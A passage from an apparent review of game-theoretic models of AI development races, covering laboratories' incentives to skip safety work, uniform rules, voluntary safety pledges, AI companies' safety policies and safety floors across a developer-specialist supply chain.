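The laboratories race because they are competing for the prize and because each ignores the hazard it creates for the others. Gan measures both effects by the reduction in cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards) that would persuade a laboratory to accept one more month of delay. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 8.3 percentage points, of which 7.5 come from the contest, 0.5 from the ignored hazard and 0.25 from the ordinary preference for earlier profits. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough.

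The contest's share of the catastrophe risk is less clear. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the laboratories already count all the hazard they add closes only the remaining 39%. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the contest and the laboratories' failure to count all the hazard strengthen each other. A laboratory that counts a third of the hazard acts as if every gain from speed were three times as large.

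A uniform requirement to spend 25% on safety, five times the usual amount, lowers the risk from 75% to 53.6%. The laboratories respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research, which shortens the race. If a common rule also sets the research share, the risk at that level of safety spending is 4.1%. Even the rule that allows only 12 months' delay, with no extra safety spending, lowers the risk more than the safety requirement alone. The White House Accord, which does not limit speed, would have the same problem.

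If just one laboratory slows to the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk is still 57%. In the model, publishing every capability finding immediately would bring all three laboratories to the common rule's pace, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. Gan notes that real laboratories publish late and keep some findings private, and that foreign rivals could use what they publish.

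### What the estimates depend on

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which chose them by judgment. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put 50% of their computing power into capability research, and sets the value of a head start to produce that result. The contest's large share of the pressure to race therefore follows partly from this assumption, because Gan attributes to the contest whatever pressure the other forces don't account for. The fitted value is at least moderate, since a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.

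Gan repeats the calculation with other inputs. The last two columns of the table give the share of the risk gap that closes when the contest is removed.

| Scenario | Risk when racing | Risk under the common rule | Contest removed first | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 75% | 5.8% | 91% | 65% |
| Full-speed race carries a 25% risk | 25% | 3.8% | 69% | 44% |
| Full-speed race lasts 36 months | 75% | 3.8% | 92% | 69% |
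| Full-speed race lasts 9 months | 77% | 9.8% | 91% | 66% |

The common rule greatly lowers the risk in every row. Its advantage is better supported than the explanation for it, because at a full-speed risk of 25% the uncounted hazard matters more on average than the contest. When Gan varies the other inputs one at a time, removing the contest first always closes at least 83% of the gap.

Some inputs are incompatible with the assumed race. If a full-speed race lasts less than about 13 months, no value of a head start makes 50% research an equilibrium. The 9-month row therefore uses the head-start value from the main scenario, and the laboratories race at the 95% limit. A full-speed risk below about 11.8% is also incompatible, because the laboratories would then devote more than 50% to research even without a contest.

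The productivity of safety research matters more than any of these inputs. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the laboratories down. If it is three quarters as productive as assumed, racing laboratories reach the 95% limit and the risk is 89%.

Gan's model also has an equivalent of the innovation zone. According to the paper, the benefit of a month's delay at a given research share is proportional to the cumulative hazard. This implies that when a full-speed race carries a risk below about 4%, laboratories maximize their joint payoff by devoting at least 50% of their computing power to capability research. A rule that held them below that share would make them worse off. In the 2020 model's short race, the innovation zone extends to a risk of 33%.

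## More competitors, and competitors who differ

Most of the races discussed so far have two equal firms. Real races often have more, and some firms are much larger or bolder than others. Han and colleagues extend their model to any number of firms and find that extra competitors widen the dilemma zone of a short race until it covers most levels of risk. This strengthens the case for a uniform rule. For catastrophic risks, models differ on whether another competitor adds to the danger, depending on who suffers the consequences of one firm's boldness.

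### Short races with N firms

If all N firms are SAFE, each gets B/(NW) of prize money a round. If all are UNSAFE, each gets (1 − p)sB/(NW). N cancels when the two amounts are compared, so all-SAFE still gives more welfare when the risk p is above 1 − 1/s.

What changes is the risk at which SAFE spreads. A firm can now have anywhere from 0 to N − 1 SAFE rivals, and the test for risk dominance gives each of these cases equal weight. A SAFE firm wins something only if every rival is SAFE too, and then it gets 1/N of the prize. An UNSAFE firm shares the prize only with other UNSAFE firms, so across the cases it gets a whole prize, half a prize, a third, and so on down to 1/N. These add up to H = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N. SAFE therefore does better when 1/N > (1 − p)sH, or

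p > 1 − 1/(sNH).

With two firms, NH is 3, which gives the earlier boundary. The table uses s = 1.5 and counts only the prize. Its last column gives the share of firms that must be SAFE before SAFE starts to spread when the risk is 0.9.

| Firms in each race | All-SAFE gives more welfare above | SAFE spreads above | All-SAFE is stable above | Share needed at a risk of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 18% |
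| 3 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 52% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 87% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.93 | no share is enough |

Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one UNSAFE firm, which then wins. If half of all firms are UNSAFE, a SAFE firm has a one in two chance of facing no UNSAFE rivals in a two-firm race, but only a one in 16 chance in a five-firm race. If anything, the formula overstates how well SAFE firms do. In a population that is exactly half SAFE, SAFE does better in five-firm races only when the risk is above 0.98.

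The last column matters for how a government would use a rule. In two-firm races at a risk of 0.9, making a fifth of the firms SAFE was enough to get the rest to copy them. With five firms in each race, the rule would have to cover nearly everyone. With seven or more, the rule would also have to be permanent, because a firm gains by being UNSAFE even when all its rivals are SAFE.

The earlier comparison of a uniform rule with no rule, for risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, also shifts. At s = 1.5, the rule costs the firms a total of 8.3 a round in the innovation zone however many of them there are. Its gain in the dilemma zone rises from 14.8 with two firms to 27.7 with five. In general, the gain exceeds the loss when

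s < 2 − 1/(NH).

This limit is 1.67 for two firms and 1.91 for five, and it stays below 2 for any number of firms. So if skipping precautions at least doubles a firm's speed, a uniform rule is worse than no rule on this measure.

Counting people other than the firms would move the welfare boundary, and adding firms can then raise or lower it. Suppose that one working product can serve all customers, who together gain as much as the whole prize, and that firms' setbacks are independent. The boundary then rises from 0.46 with two firms to 0.59 with five, because five careless firms rarely all fail. But if customers gain nothing extra and each setback does outsiders harm worth half the prize, the boundary falls from 0.17 with two firms to 0.10 with five, because there are more accidents.

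### Long races and the cost of repeated precautions

In a long race, N firms divide a fixed income b each round, and each SAFE firm pays the full safety cost c. All-SAFE gives more welfare when

p > 1 − (b − Nc)/((1 − d)b).

This formula has 1 − d where the two-firm formula had 1 − d². For simplicity, Han and colleagues assume that an investigation exposes every UNSAFE firm in the race or none of them, so no firm gains from another's exposure.

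Without detection, the boundary is Nc/b. With b = 6 and c = 1, it rises from 0.33 for two firms to 0.50 for three and 0.83 for five. Five SAFE firms each earn 1.2 a round and spend 1 on precautions, leaving 0.2. If all five skipped the precautions, they would do better unless setbacks destroyed more than five sixths of their earnings. With six SAFE firms, each would spend everything it earned on precautions.

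Conditionally safe firms spread above c/b, or 0.17, regardless of the number of firms. With the paper's payoffs, the range in which firms are too cautious therefore grows from 0.17–0.33 with two firms to 0.17–0.83 with five. Taken literally, this would be a strong case for encouraging risk in long races with many firms.

The excess caution arises because the payoffs again omit the setback risk that a conditionally safe firm runs once it has switched to UNSAFE. Including that risk raises the boundary for conditional safety to the welfare boundary for any N, which eliminates the excess caution. Without retaliation, firms are not cautious enough. In the five-firm example, always SAFE firms spread only when the risk exceeds 0.99.

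The rise in the welfare boundary also depends on safety costing a firm with a fifth of the market as much as one with half. That may be roughly right for a fixed cost, such as building a testing laboratory. It is wrong for checks on each product or customer, which cost a small firm less. If precautions always took a third of a firm's income, the boundary would stay at 0.33. Firms could also share the fixed costs, or some might leave a market that could not support them all. The formula shows that it is wasteful for many small firms to repeat the same safety work. A shared testing body would fix that without anyone taking more risk.

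### Whether another competitor adds to a catastrophic risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of AI races, connects the number of competitors with what they know about each other. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins the race. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. If there is no disaster, the winner receives 1 and every other team receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If there is a disaster, every team receives 0.

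If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, the risk of disaster is

1 − μ/(eN),

or zero if μ is at least eN. Cutting precautions slightly improves a team's odds by the same amount whatever the number of teams. But the team's own carelessness can cause a disaster only if it wins, which happens one time in N. With more teams, each has less reason to worry about its own precautions.

The next table applies the paper's formulas at an enmity of 0.5. A team that drops all precautions can make up the largest possible gap in capability when μ = 1, but only a fifth of that gap when μ = 5.

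| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts its precautions if the second team is close behind, which is more likely when there are more teams.

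Armstrong and colleagues conclude that ignorance is safest, but their conclusion depends on the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive. In the same model, states compete less when they see a wide gap between them, which ignorance would hide. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

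*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. It finds that the race is most dangerous with two competitors and becomes safer with more. In its model, each player chooses how powerful to let its technology become. If the most powerful technology crosses an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise, player i, with power x_i, wins with probability x_i^α divided by the sum of all players' x^α. A higher α makes an advantage in power more decisive.

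A player that goes further than the others now bears all the added danger, whether or not it would have won. But it gains less when it has more rivals, because a small increase in power is less likely to beat them all. The table shows the lowest risk of catastrophe that players can sustain when the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm they would suffer from a catastrophe and the risk rises in proportion to power.

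| Players | Moderately decisive (α = 3) | Very decisive (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34% |

Polborn's own formula gives a steeper fall, to 2.6% and 21% with ten players. But it is based only on whether a player would gain from being slightly bolder, and with many rivals a player can gain from being much bolder even when being slightly bolder wouldn't help. The figures in the table account for these larger changes. They still fall as players join, but only slightly when the race is very decisive.

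The result also assumes that newcomers are no bolder than the existing players. In Polborn's model, everyone matches the most reckless player, because a player who holds back falls behind without making anyone safer. Suppose a third player joins two others at α = 3, and the newcomer values winning at three tenths of the harm from a catastrophe instead of one tenth. The risk then rises from 6.7% to 15.4%. A larger field is more likely to include such a player.

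A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modeled the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks, and found that more firms make it riskier. In their model, safety takes scarce resources that a firm could use for speed. If more firms divide the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Gan likewise finds that more laboratories make each one race harder, as long as the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on their number.

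The 2026 paper also identifies a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, much as in Tan's "suicide region". Tan maintains that the cancellation behind that result still holds with more than two players. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical size. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because they can invest in both safety and speed. Limits on computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry less safe. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

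Consolidation has a similar but limited effect in the 2020 race model. With a single firm, NH is 1 and the dilemma zone disappears. But merging five competitors into two only narrows the zone from 0.61 to 0.44 at s = 1.5, because adding a second firm creates most of the conflict. A monopolist would still ignore harm to outsiders, and mergers reduce the variety of research approaches. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms decide only once in both this model and that of Armstrong and colleagues, so neither can show whether a smaller group would find it easier to slow down together during a race.

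### When a few firms have many rivals

In the 2020 model, every firm is equally likely to compete with any other. Cimpeanu and colleagues instead place firms on networks, where each link is a separate two-firm race and firms copy only their rivals. The results hardly change on a grid where every firm has four rivals, but they change a lot on networks of 1,000 firms where most have few rivals and a small number, called hubs, have very many.

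In short races on these networks, firms stay SAFE over much more of the dilemma zone, especially if a firm's rivals also tend to compete with each other. The improvement is greatest towards the top of the zone, where hubs become SAFE first and others follow. There is little improvement near the bottom, where the paper still recommends regulation. In the innovation zone, the hubs tend to be UNSAFE.

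A hub with 50 rivals shows why this might happen. In the main short-race example, at a risk of 0.5, a SAFE firm earns about 50 a round from each SAFE rival, while an UNSAFE firm earns about 75 from a SAFE rival and 37.5 from an UNSAFE one. If only ten of its rivals are SAFE, a SAFE hub earns 500 a round. A small UNSAFE firm with two rivals earns at most 150, so it copies the hub, even though being UNSAFE pays more in any single race. Once all 50 rivals have copied it, the hub earns 2,500. An UNSAFE hub whose rivals all copied it would earn 1,875. At a risk of 0.1 it would earn 3,375, so the UNSAFE hub does better there.

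This works only because firms compare total earnings. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each firm's earnings by its number of rivals, the networks behave almost like populations without hubs. A small company that judges a large one by profit per product rather than size would have no reason to copy its safety practices.

The researchers also tested a targeted rule that forced some firms to be SAFE permanently, starting with the hubs, the firms with the most rivals. In short races at a risk of 0.5, safety across the network rose sharply as the rule was applied to the hubs, then levelled off as it was extended to less connected firms. Starting with the less connected firms did not produce the same rise. At a risk of 0.1, where the rule does harm, the other firms stopped being UNSAFE much more slowly. A regulator unsure of the risk would therefore lose less by applying the rule only to the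 hubs than by applying it to every firm.

Mistaken rules do more harm in long races. Forcing only the largest hub to be SAFE was usually enough to make all 1,000 firms SAFE, even at a risk of 0.1, where welfare is higher if every firm is UNSAFE. When every firm could meet every other, forcing a tenth of them to be SAFE had very little effect in long or short races.

The paper's main text reports that binding a small minority can ease the conflict in nearly all cases. In the supplement, however, making a tenth of the hubs SAFE did not end the conflict in short races, and giving those hubs extra speed or very large subsidies helped only slightly.

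Binding a few firms looks even less effective when all the competitors are in the same race. Suppose a rule makes the three largest of five firms SAFE. Those three win nothing if either of the other two is UNSAFE. Under the earlier test, SAFE spreads between the other two firms only when the risk is above 0.91, compared with 0.94 when all five are free to choose. The rule would barely change the two firms' conduct, and its main effect would be to give them the prize.

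Size may also be the wrong thing to target, because the boldest firm need not be the largest. In Polborn's three-player example, preventing the boldest player from going further than the other two would choose between themselves cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15.4% to 6.1%. Restricting one of the careful players instead would leave the boldest free to go further.

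## One penalty for every risk level, and voluntary pledges as an alternative

A regulator that cannot tell which races are dangerous may penalise every UNSAFE firm equally. If the penalty works by slowing firms down, a mild one slows most of them without making them SAFE, and a severe one makes them SAFE even where that leaves them worse off. Han and colleagues propose an alternative in which firms choose whether to pledge to be SAFE, and only those that break a pledge are penalised. In a race between two firms, this comes close to a perfectly targeted rule without anyone having to measure the risk. But the scheme serves only the firms' own interests, and the conditional promises that AI companies have made so far lack most of the features that make it work.

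### A penalty on speed

An example with invented penalties illustrates the problem. In a short race with s = 1.5, where only the prize counts and an all-SAFE industry has a welfare of 1, an all-UNSAFE industry has a welfare of 1.5(1 − p). A regulator slows every UNSAFE firm, for instance by halting its work during investigations. A weak penalty leaves UNSAFE firms 1.1 times as fast as SAFE ones, and a strong penalty removes their whole speed advantage. The last column of the table averages over risks spread evenly between 0 and 1.

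| Penalty | Welfare at p = 0.1 | Welfare at p = 0.6 | Welfare at p = 0.75 | Average over all risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Weak | 0.99 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Strong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The weak penalty deters no firms at a risk of 0.1 or 0.6. It only delays the prize, which cuts welfare by about 27% in both races. It helps at 0.75, because SAFE spreads above a risk of 0.70 with the penalty, compared with 0.78 without it. The strong penalty makes firms choose SAFE in every race, which lowers welfare by 0.35 at a risk of 0.1 and raises it by 0.40 at 0.6. If those two were the only kinds of race, the strong penalty would be better than no penalty when more than 47% of races were the riskier kind.

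No intermediate penalty deters firms from choosing UNSAFE at a risk of 0.6 without also deterring them at 0.1. As long as an UNSAFE firm is even slightly faster than a SAFE one, it takes the whole prize, so the risk threshold above which SAFE spreads cannot fall below 0.67. Once the penalty removes the whole speed advantage, the two firms tie, skipping precautions only adds risk, and the threshold drops to zero.

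A penalty of fixed size also works better in some races than in others. Taking 0.5 off an UNSAFE firm's speed is enough when s is 1.5. When s is 2, UNSAFE firms are still 1.5 times as fast as SAFE ones after the penalty, so at a risk of 0.6 it deters nobody and lowers welfare from 0.80 to 0.60.

Much of this trouble comes from slowing firms down instead of charging them money. Suppose that every UNSAFE firm pays the public a fine of 1 per round, which is what a SAFE firm earns when its rival is SAFE too. The model's payoffs, though not the published papers, then give a simple result:

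- Against a SAFE rival, an UNSAFE firm averages 2(1 − p)s − 1, and a SAFE firm earns 1.
- Against an UNSAFE rival, an UNSAFE firm averages (1 − p)s − 1, and a SAFE firm earns nothing.

In both cases SAFE is the better choice exactly when (1 − p)s is less than 1, which is also when all-SAFE gives more welfare. At a risk of 0.1, both firms stay UNSAFE, and each keeps 0.35 and pays 1 to the public, so no welfare is lost. A uniform fine can therefore separate low-risk races from high-risk ones. To set the fine, the regulator must know the size of the prize and the normal length of the race, but not the risk. It must also collect the fine from firms that a setback has ruined, perhaps by taking a deposit in advance.

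### Firms that punish or reward each other

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) studies penalties and rewards that come from the competitors themselves. It adds two strategies to the short race, and firms using either one are always SAFE. A punishing firm slows down a rival that was UNSAFE in the previous round, perhaps by reporting it to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to work with it. A rewarding firm speeds up a SAFE rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Both interventions also slow the firm that makes them.

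Punishment can work even when it costs the punisher as much speed as it takes from the rival. If both lose an amount x that is less than s, the paper's payoffs imply that punishing firms spread against UNSAFE ones when

p > 1 − 1/(3s − 2x),

provided the race has many rounds. At s = 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.78 without punishment to 0.71 when x is 0.5, and to 0.60 when x is 1. If x is at least 1.5, both firms stop completely and neither ever wins. The threshold is then 0.33, the very bottom of the dilemma zone. Since the two kinds of firm now get nothing from each other, only their success against their own kind matters, and that is the same comparison that decides which conduct gives more welfare.

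In ordinary social dilemmas, by contrast, punishment helps only when the punisher loses little relative to the harm it inflicts. Here it can help even if it slows the punisher a lot, because a SAFE firm facing an UNSAFE one would have lost anyway and so gives up little by slowing down. But unless the punishment stops both firms, the UNSAFE one still wins, and the delay would not deter a firm that cares about the total prize and has no other race to move on to.

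Punishment also tends to fade once it has succeeded. At a risk of 0.75, with both firms losing 1 and weak imitation (β = 0.01), Han and colleagues found that a population of 100 firms spent 34% of its time all-UNSAFE. The paper's formulas give about 96% if firms can only be always SAFE or always UNSAFE. The 34% remains because punishers earn the same as other SAFE firms when there is nobody to punish, so their numbers drift, sometimes to zero, and UNSAFE firms can then return.

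Over-regulation occurs when punishment slows the punisher only a little but slows its rival a lot. Suppose a punisher lowers its own speed by 0.3 to lower an UNSAFE rival's by 1. The punisher continues at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5, so the punisher wins the whole prize. Punishing firms then spread at the expense of UNSAFE ones at any level of risk, including levels at which both firms would earn more by being UNSAFE. In the paper's low-risk case (p = 0.25), such punishment substantially reduced useful risk-taking.

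Rewards did not have this drawback, but they work only if the rival gains more than the giver gives up. When each firm gave up 1 to give its rival 1, the population at a risk of 0.75 was UNSAFE 90% of the time. When firms gave up 1.5 to give a rival 3 or take 3 away, the population was UNSAFE 16% of the time with rewards and 26% with punishment. Under stronger imitation (β = 0.1), the figures were 0% and 72%. By the paper's formulas, punishing firms must make up about 28% of an otherwise UNSAFE industry before they spread, compared with 18% for rewarding firms.

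Firms that reward others almost disappear in these calculations. They replace the UNSAFE firms, but always SAFE firms then replace them by accepting their help, giving none and winning the race. At low risk, UNSAFE firms in turn replace the always SAFE firms, which is why rewards do no harm there. However, the favourable result assumes that help can make careful work faster than careless work, which is true in few industries. At these rates, two firms that help each other develop 2.5 times as fast as two ordinary SAFE firms, and faster than two UNSAFE ones.

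Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the risk is still unknown, and strong penalties when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft models and medical products. But when firms in their model could use either, firms that punished displaced those that rewarded, and the population played UNSAFE 41% of the time at a risk of 0.75. A government that preferred rewards would probably have to provide them itself.

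### Pledges that firms may refuse

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) start from the same difficulty in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Penalising UNSAFE conduct only in the dilemma zone would require knowing the risk and the speed advantage in advance, when there is little evidence about either. They therefore let the two firms decide before the race whether to pledge to be SAFE, and the pledge takes effect only if both make it. A firm that refuses can be UNSAFE without penalty, while one that pledges and is then UNSAFE may lose speed.

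The firms follow one of five strategies, to which the table gives descriptive names.

| Strategy | Pledges? | Conduct if both pledge | Conduct otherwise | Punishes a broken pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pledger | Yes | SAFE | UNSAFE | No |
| Punishing pledger | Yes | SAFE | UNSAFE | Yes |
| Cheat | Yes | UNSAFE | UNSAFE | No |
| Open risk-taker | No | Does not arise | UNSAFE | No |
| Unpledged safe firm | No | Does not arise | SAFE | No |

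The scheme can target risk because pledgers race against anyone who refuses. In the units of the earlier illustration, and leaving out the small cost of pledging, two pledgers earn 1 each. A pledger that meets an open risk-taker becomes UNSAFE, so each earns (1 − p)s. Two open risk-takers also earn (1 − p)s each. Pledging is therefore the better strategy whenever

1 > (1 − p)s,

or p > 1 − 1/s, which is the welfare boundary. The factor of 3 that kept firms UNSAFE in the original short race has gone, because an open risk-taker can no longer take the prize from a careful firm.

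When the risk is 0.1, two open risk-takers earn 1.35 each and would do worse by pledging. When it is 0.6, they earn 0.60 each and both gain by pledging. Firms learn this without calculating it, by trying pledges, comparing their earnings and copying whoever does better.

Pledging can also start to spread with very few firms. In the 2020 example, at a risk of 0.7, SAFE conduct began to spread only if about 79% of firms were already SAFE. A single pledger among open risk-takers behaves as they do and earns the same, minus the cost of the pledge. Once there are two pledgers, they do better than the rest whenever they meet each other. An industry that starts out entirely UNSAFE could therefore change as firms imitate the pledgers.

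Cheats are the reason the scheme needs penalties. Without them, a cheat would take the whole prize from an honest pledger, and the original dilemma would return. Han and colleagues first leave punishment to the firms, with s = 1.5 and a penalty that takes 1 from the cheat's speed. The results by zone are:

- In the innovation zone, open risk-takers dominate, so firms are UNSAFE where that gives them more.
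- In the lower part of the dilemma zone, punishing pledgers dominate.
- In the rest of the dilemma zone and in the compliance zone, unpledged safe firms dominate.

The last result is not obvious, since a pledger races against an unpledged safe firm and takes the prize. It holds because, above a risk of 0.67, a pledger entering an industry of unpledged safe firms would lose more from setbacks than it gained from winning.

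How much punishing slows the punisher also matters here. When it slows the punisher by 0.3, the punisher beats the cheat, and firms are SAFE more often in the dilemma zone. When it slows the punisher by 1, the punisher stops and the cheat wins at a speed of 0.5, so some cheats survive. The researchers suggest attacking a cheat's public reputation as a more effective penalty. Their main results also held when imitation was ten times weaker or stronger.

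In another version of the model, an institution such as the European Union or the United Nations slowed firms that broke their pledges, without any loss to the other firms. Pledgers no longer had to punish anyone, so they could not leave the punishing to others. The results were similar. When the institution instead penalised every UNSAFE firm, whether or not it had pledged, it again suppressed useful risk-taking at low risk. Halving the penalty from 1 to 0.5 reduced that harm but also made the rule less effective in the dilemma zone.

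The institution can ignore the risk when it sets the penalty, but it still needs to know the speed of the fastest available shortcut so that it can make the penalty large enough. A penalty of 1 makes a cheat slower than an honest pledger only if s is below 2. At s = 2.5, the cheat would still be 50% faster, and cheating would spread among honest pledgers up to a risk of 0.78, although all-SAFE is better for the firms once the risk exceeds 0.60.

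### Hidden breaches, larger races and harm to outsiders

In the model, the other firm or the institution sees every breach in time to slow the cheat down. Suppose instead that the institution catches a cheat with probability m, and that a cheat it catches loses the prize. Honest pledging is then stable if

m > 1 − 1/(2(1 − p)s).

At s = 1.5, the institution has to catch about half of all cheats when the risk is just above the bottom of the dilemma zone, 17% when the risk is 0.6, and none when it is above 0.67. So the scheme can work with quite poor monitoring, as long as the penalty arrives before the race ends.

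A penalty that slows a developer down has little effect if the developer skips precautions only in the last stretch of the race. A regulator that can withhold the prize has an advantage in such cases. Han and colleagues note that a vaccine developer cannot profit until the authorities approve its product, whereas an AI developer can usually deploy its system at once.

The model also covers only two firms, leaving pledges among larger groups to future work. In the most direct extension, firms would be SAFE only if every competitor in the race pledged. Pledging would still be advantageous above the same risk, 1 − 1/s, but one refusal would make every firm UNSAFE. If 80% of firms pledge, a pledger finds an agreement in 80% of two-firm races but only 41% of five-firm races. Monitoring would also have to improve, because a lone cheat among five firms wins five times its usual share. At a risk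 of 0.6, the institution would have to catch two thirds of cheats in five-firm races, compared with a sixth in two-firm races.

The pledgers could carry on without the firm that refused, but that firm would then win the whole prize. A state or company that cares more about winning than the others do could therefore wreck the agreement however the pledge was written.

Harm to outsiders is a more basic problem, because firms decide whether to pledge based on their own interests, not society's. Such harm lowers the risk level above which safety is better for society. If each setback does outsiders harm equal to a firm's share of the prize, for example, that level falls to 0.17, but firms still refuse to pledge until the risk reaches 0.33.

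Retaliation makes this worse because when a pledger responds to another firm's refusal to pledge by skipping its own precautions, outsiders face two careless firms instead of one. Making firms pay for the harm to outsiders would correct the pledging boundary, since an UNSAFE firm's average earnings would fall by exactly what outsiders lose. If the harm is too large for any firm to pay for, a voluntary pledge cannot replace a binding rule.

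### What AI companies have promised

A pledge in this model differs from restraint by a single company, which achieves little when the danger is shared. In Gan's model, one laboratory that slows to the pace set by a common rule achieves only 27% of the rule's reduction in risk. If one laboratory adopts a milder limit, using 10% of its computing power for capability research, it achieves 30% of what the limit would achieve if every laboratory adopted it.

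Anthropic gave a similar reason for abandoning a unilateral promise. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's policy for managing catastrophic risks, used to define capability levels and the safeguards required at each. Semafor reported that the company was to stop training any model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe.

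In February, Anthropic (2026) released a third version of the policy without that promise. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The new version includes an appendix entitled "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

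Since its second version (2025), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks from advanced models, has included an explicit clause about rivals. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would still have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May 2026 on its legal duties in California and the European Union, it still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

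Like the model's pledge, the OpenAI clause makes one company's caution depend on another's, but it takes effect much later. A pledger in the model knows before the race whether its rival has agreed to be SAFE. OpenAI would respond only after a rival had released a dangerous system, and in a short race the rival may already have won by then.

The limits on OpenAI's response also make it a weaker threat. A company that relaxes its safeguards but stays more careful than its rival is probably still slower. In the race model, it would still lose the whole prize, so the rival would have as much reason as before to refuse. Matching the rival's carelessness would remove the rival's speed advantage but expose the public to a second careless developer. The limits are therefore sensible for a technology that could harm outsiders.

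Both companies also write and revise their own policies. In the model, a pledge lasts for the whole race and breaking it brings a penalty, whereas Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause by publishing a new version of its policy. The White House Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, so it does not enforce such pledges either. Han and colleagues expect that a race between developers in different countries would need an international body to enforce them.

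## Rules that bind only one part of the supply chain

In the race models, each competitor builds a whole product by itself. When one company builds a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it, a regulator also has to decide which of them must comply. Laufer and colleagues find that a weak safety standard for the second company alone can leave the product less safe than it would be with no standard. The first company does less safety work because it knows the second must make up the difference.

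### A developer and a specialist

In the simplest version of the model, a developer such as OpenAI brings a product to a level of safety x. A specialist, such as a company that makes software for summarising doctors' notes, then raises it to a final level y. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with y. Each pays for its own safety work, and doing twice as much costs four times as much. If the revenue and cost parameters are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, then

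- the developer earns y/2 − x², and
- the specialist earns y/2 − (y − x)².

A regulator can set a minimum safety level, or floor, for either the developer or the specialist. The specialist's floor applies to the finished product, so the developer's work counts towards it. If either company would lose money by complying, it quits and both earn nothing.

Without a rule, each company adds safety until the next small improvement would cost as much as the company's half of the extra revenue. Both stop at 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.50 and each company earns 0.1875.

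### How a floor can lower safety

A safety floor of 0.40 that binds only the specialist lowers the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.40, because it changes what happens if the developer does nothing. Without the rule, the specialist would add only its usual 0.25, and the developer would earn 0.125. With the rule, the specialist has to bring the product up to 0.40 by itself, and the developer earns 0.20 at no cost. That is more than the 0.1875 it earned before the rule, so the developer stops doing safety work. The specialist complies because it still makes a small profit of 0.04.

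With any floor f in this range, the developer earns f/2 by supplying nothing. This is better for it than carrying on as before when

f/2 > 0.1875,

or f > 0.375. The specialist can meet the whole floor without a loss as long as f/2 is at least f², which is true up to 0.50. Every floor between 0.375 and 0.50 therefore makes the product less safe. A regulator that raised the floor gradually from zero would see no effect at first. Just above 0.375, safety would suddenly drop by a quarter, and it would not return to its original level until the floor reached 0.50.

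Also giving the developer a floor of 0.25 prevents this. The developer cannot withdraw, the specialist adds its usual 0.25, and the product stays at 0.50. A lower floor for the developer only partly prevents it. If the developer must supply at least g, it earns f/2 − g² by doing the minimum, so the specialist's floor f backfires when it is between 0.375 + 2g² and 0.50. At g = 0.10 the range is still 0.395 to 0.50, and it disappears only when g reaches 0.25.

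The table compares several rules, using the paper's formulas.

| Floor for the developer | Floor for the specialist | Developer supplies | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
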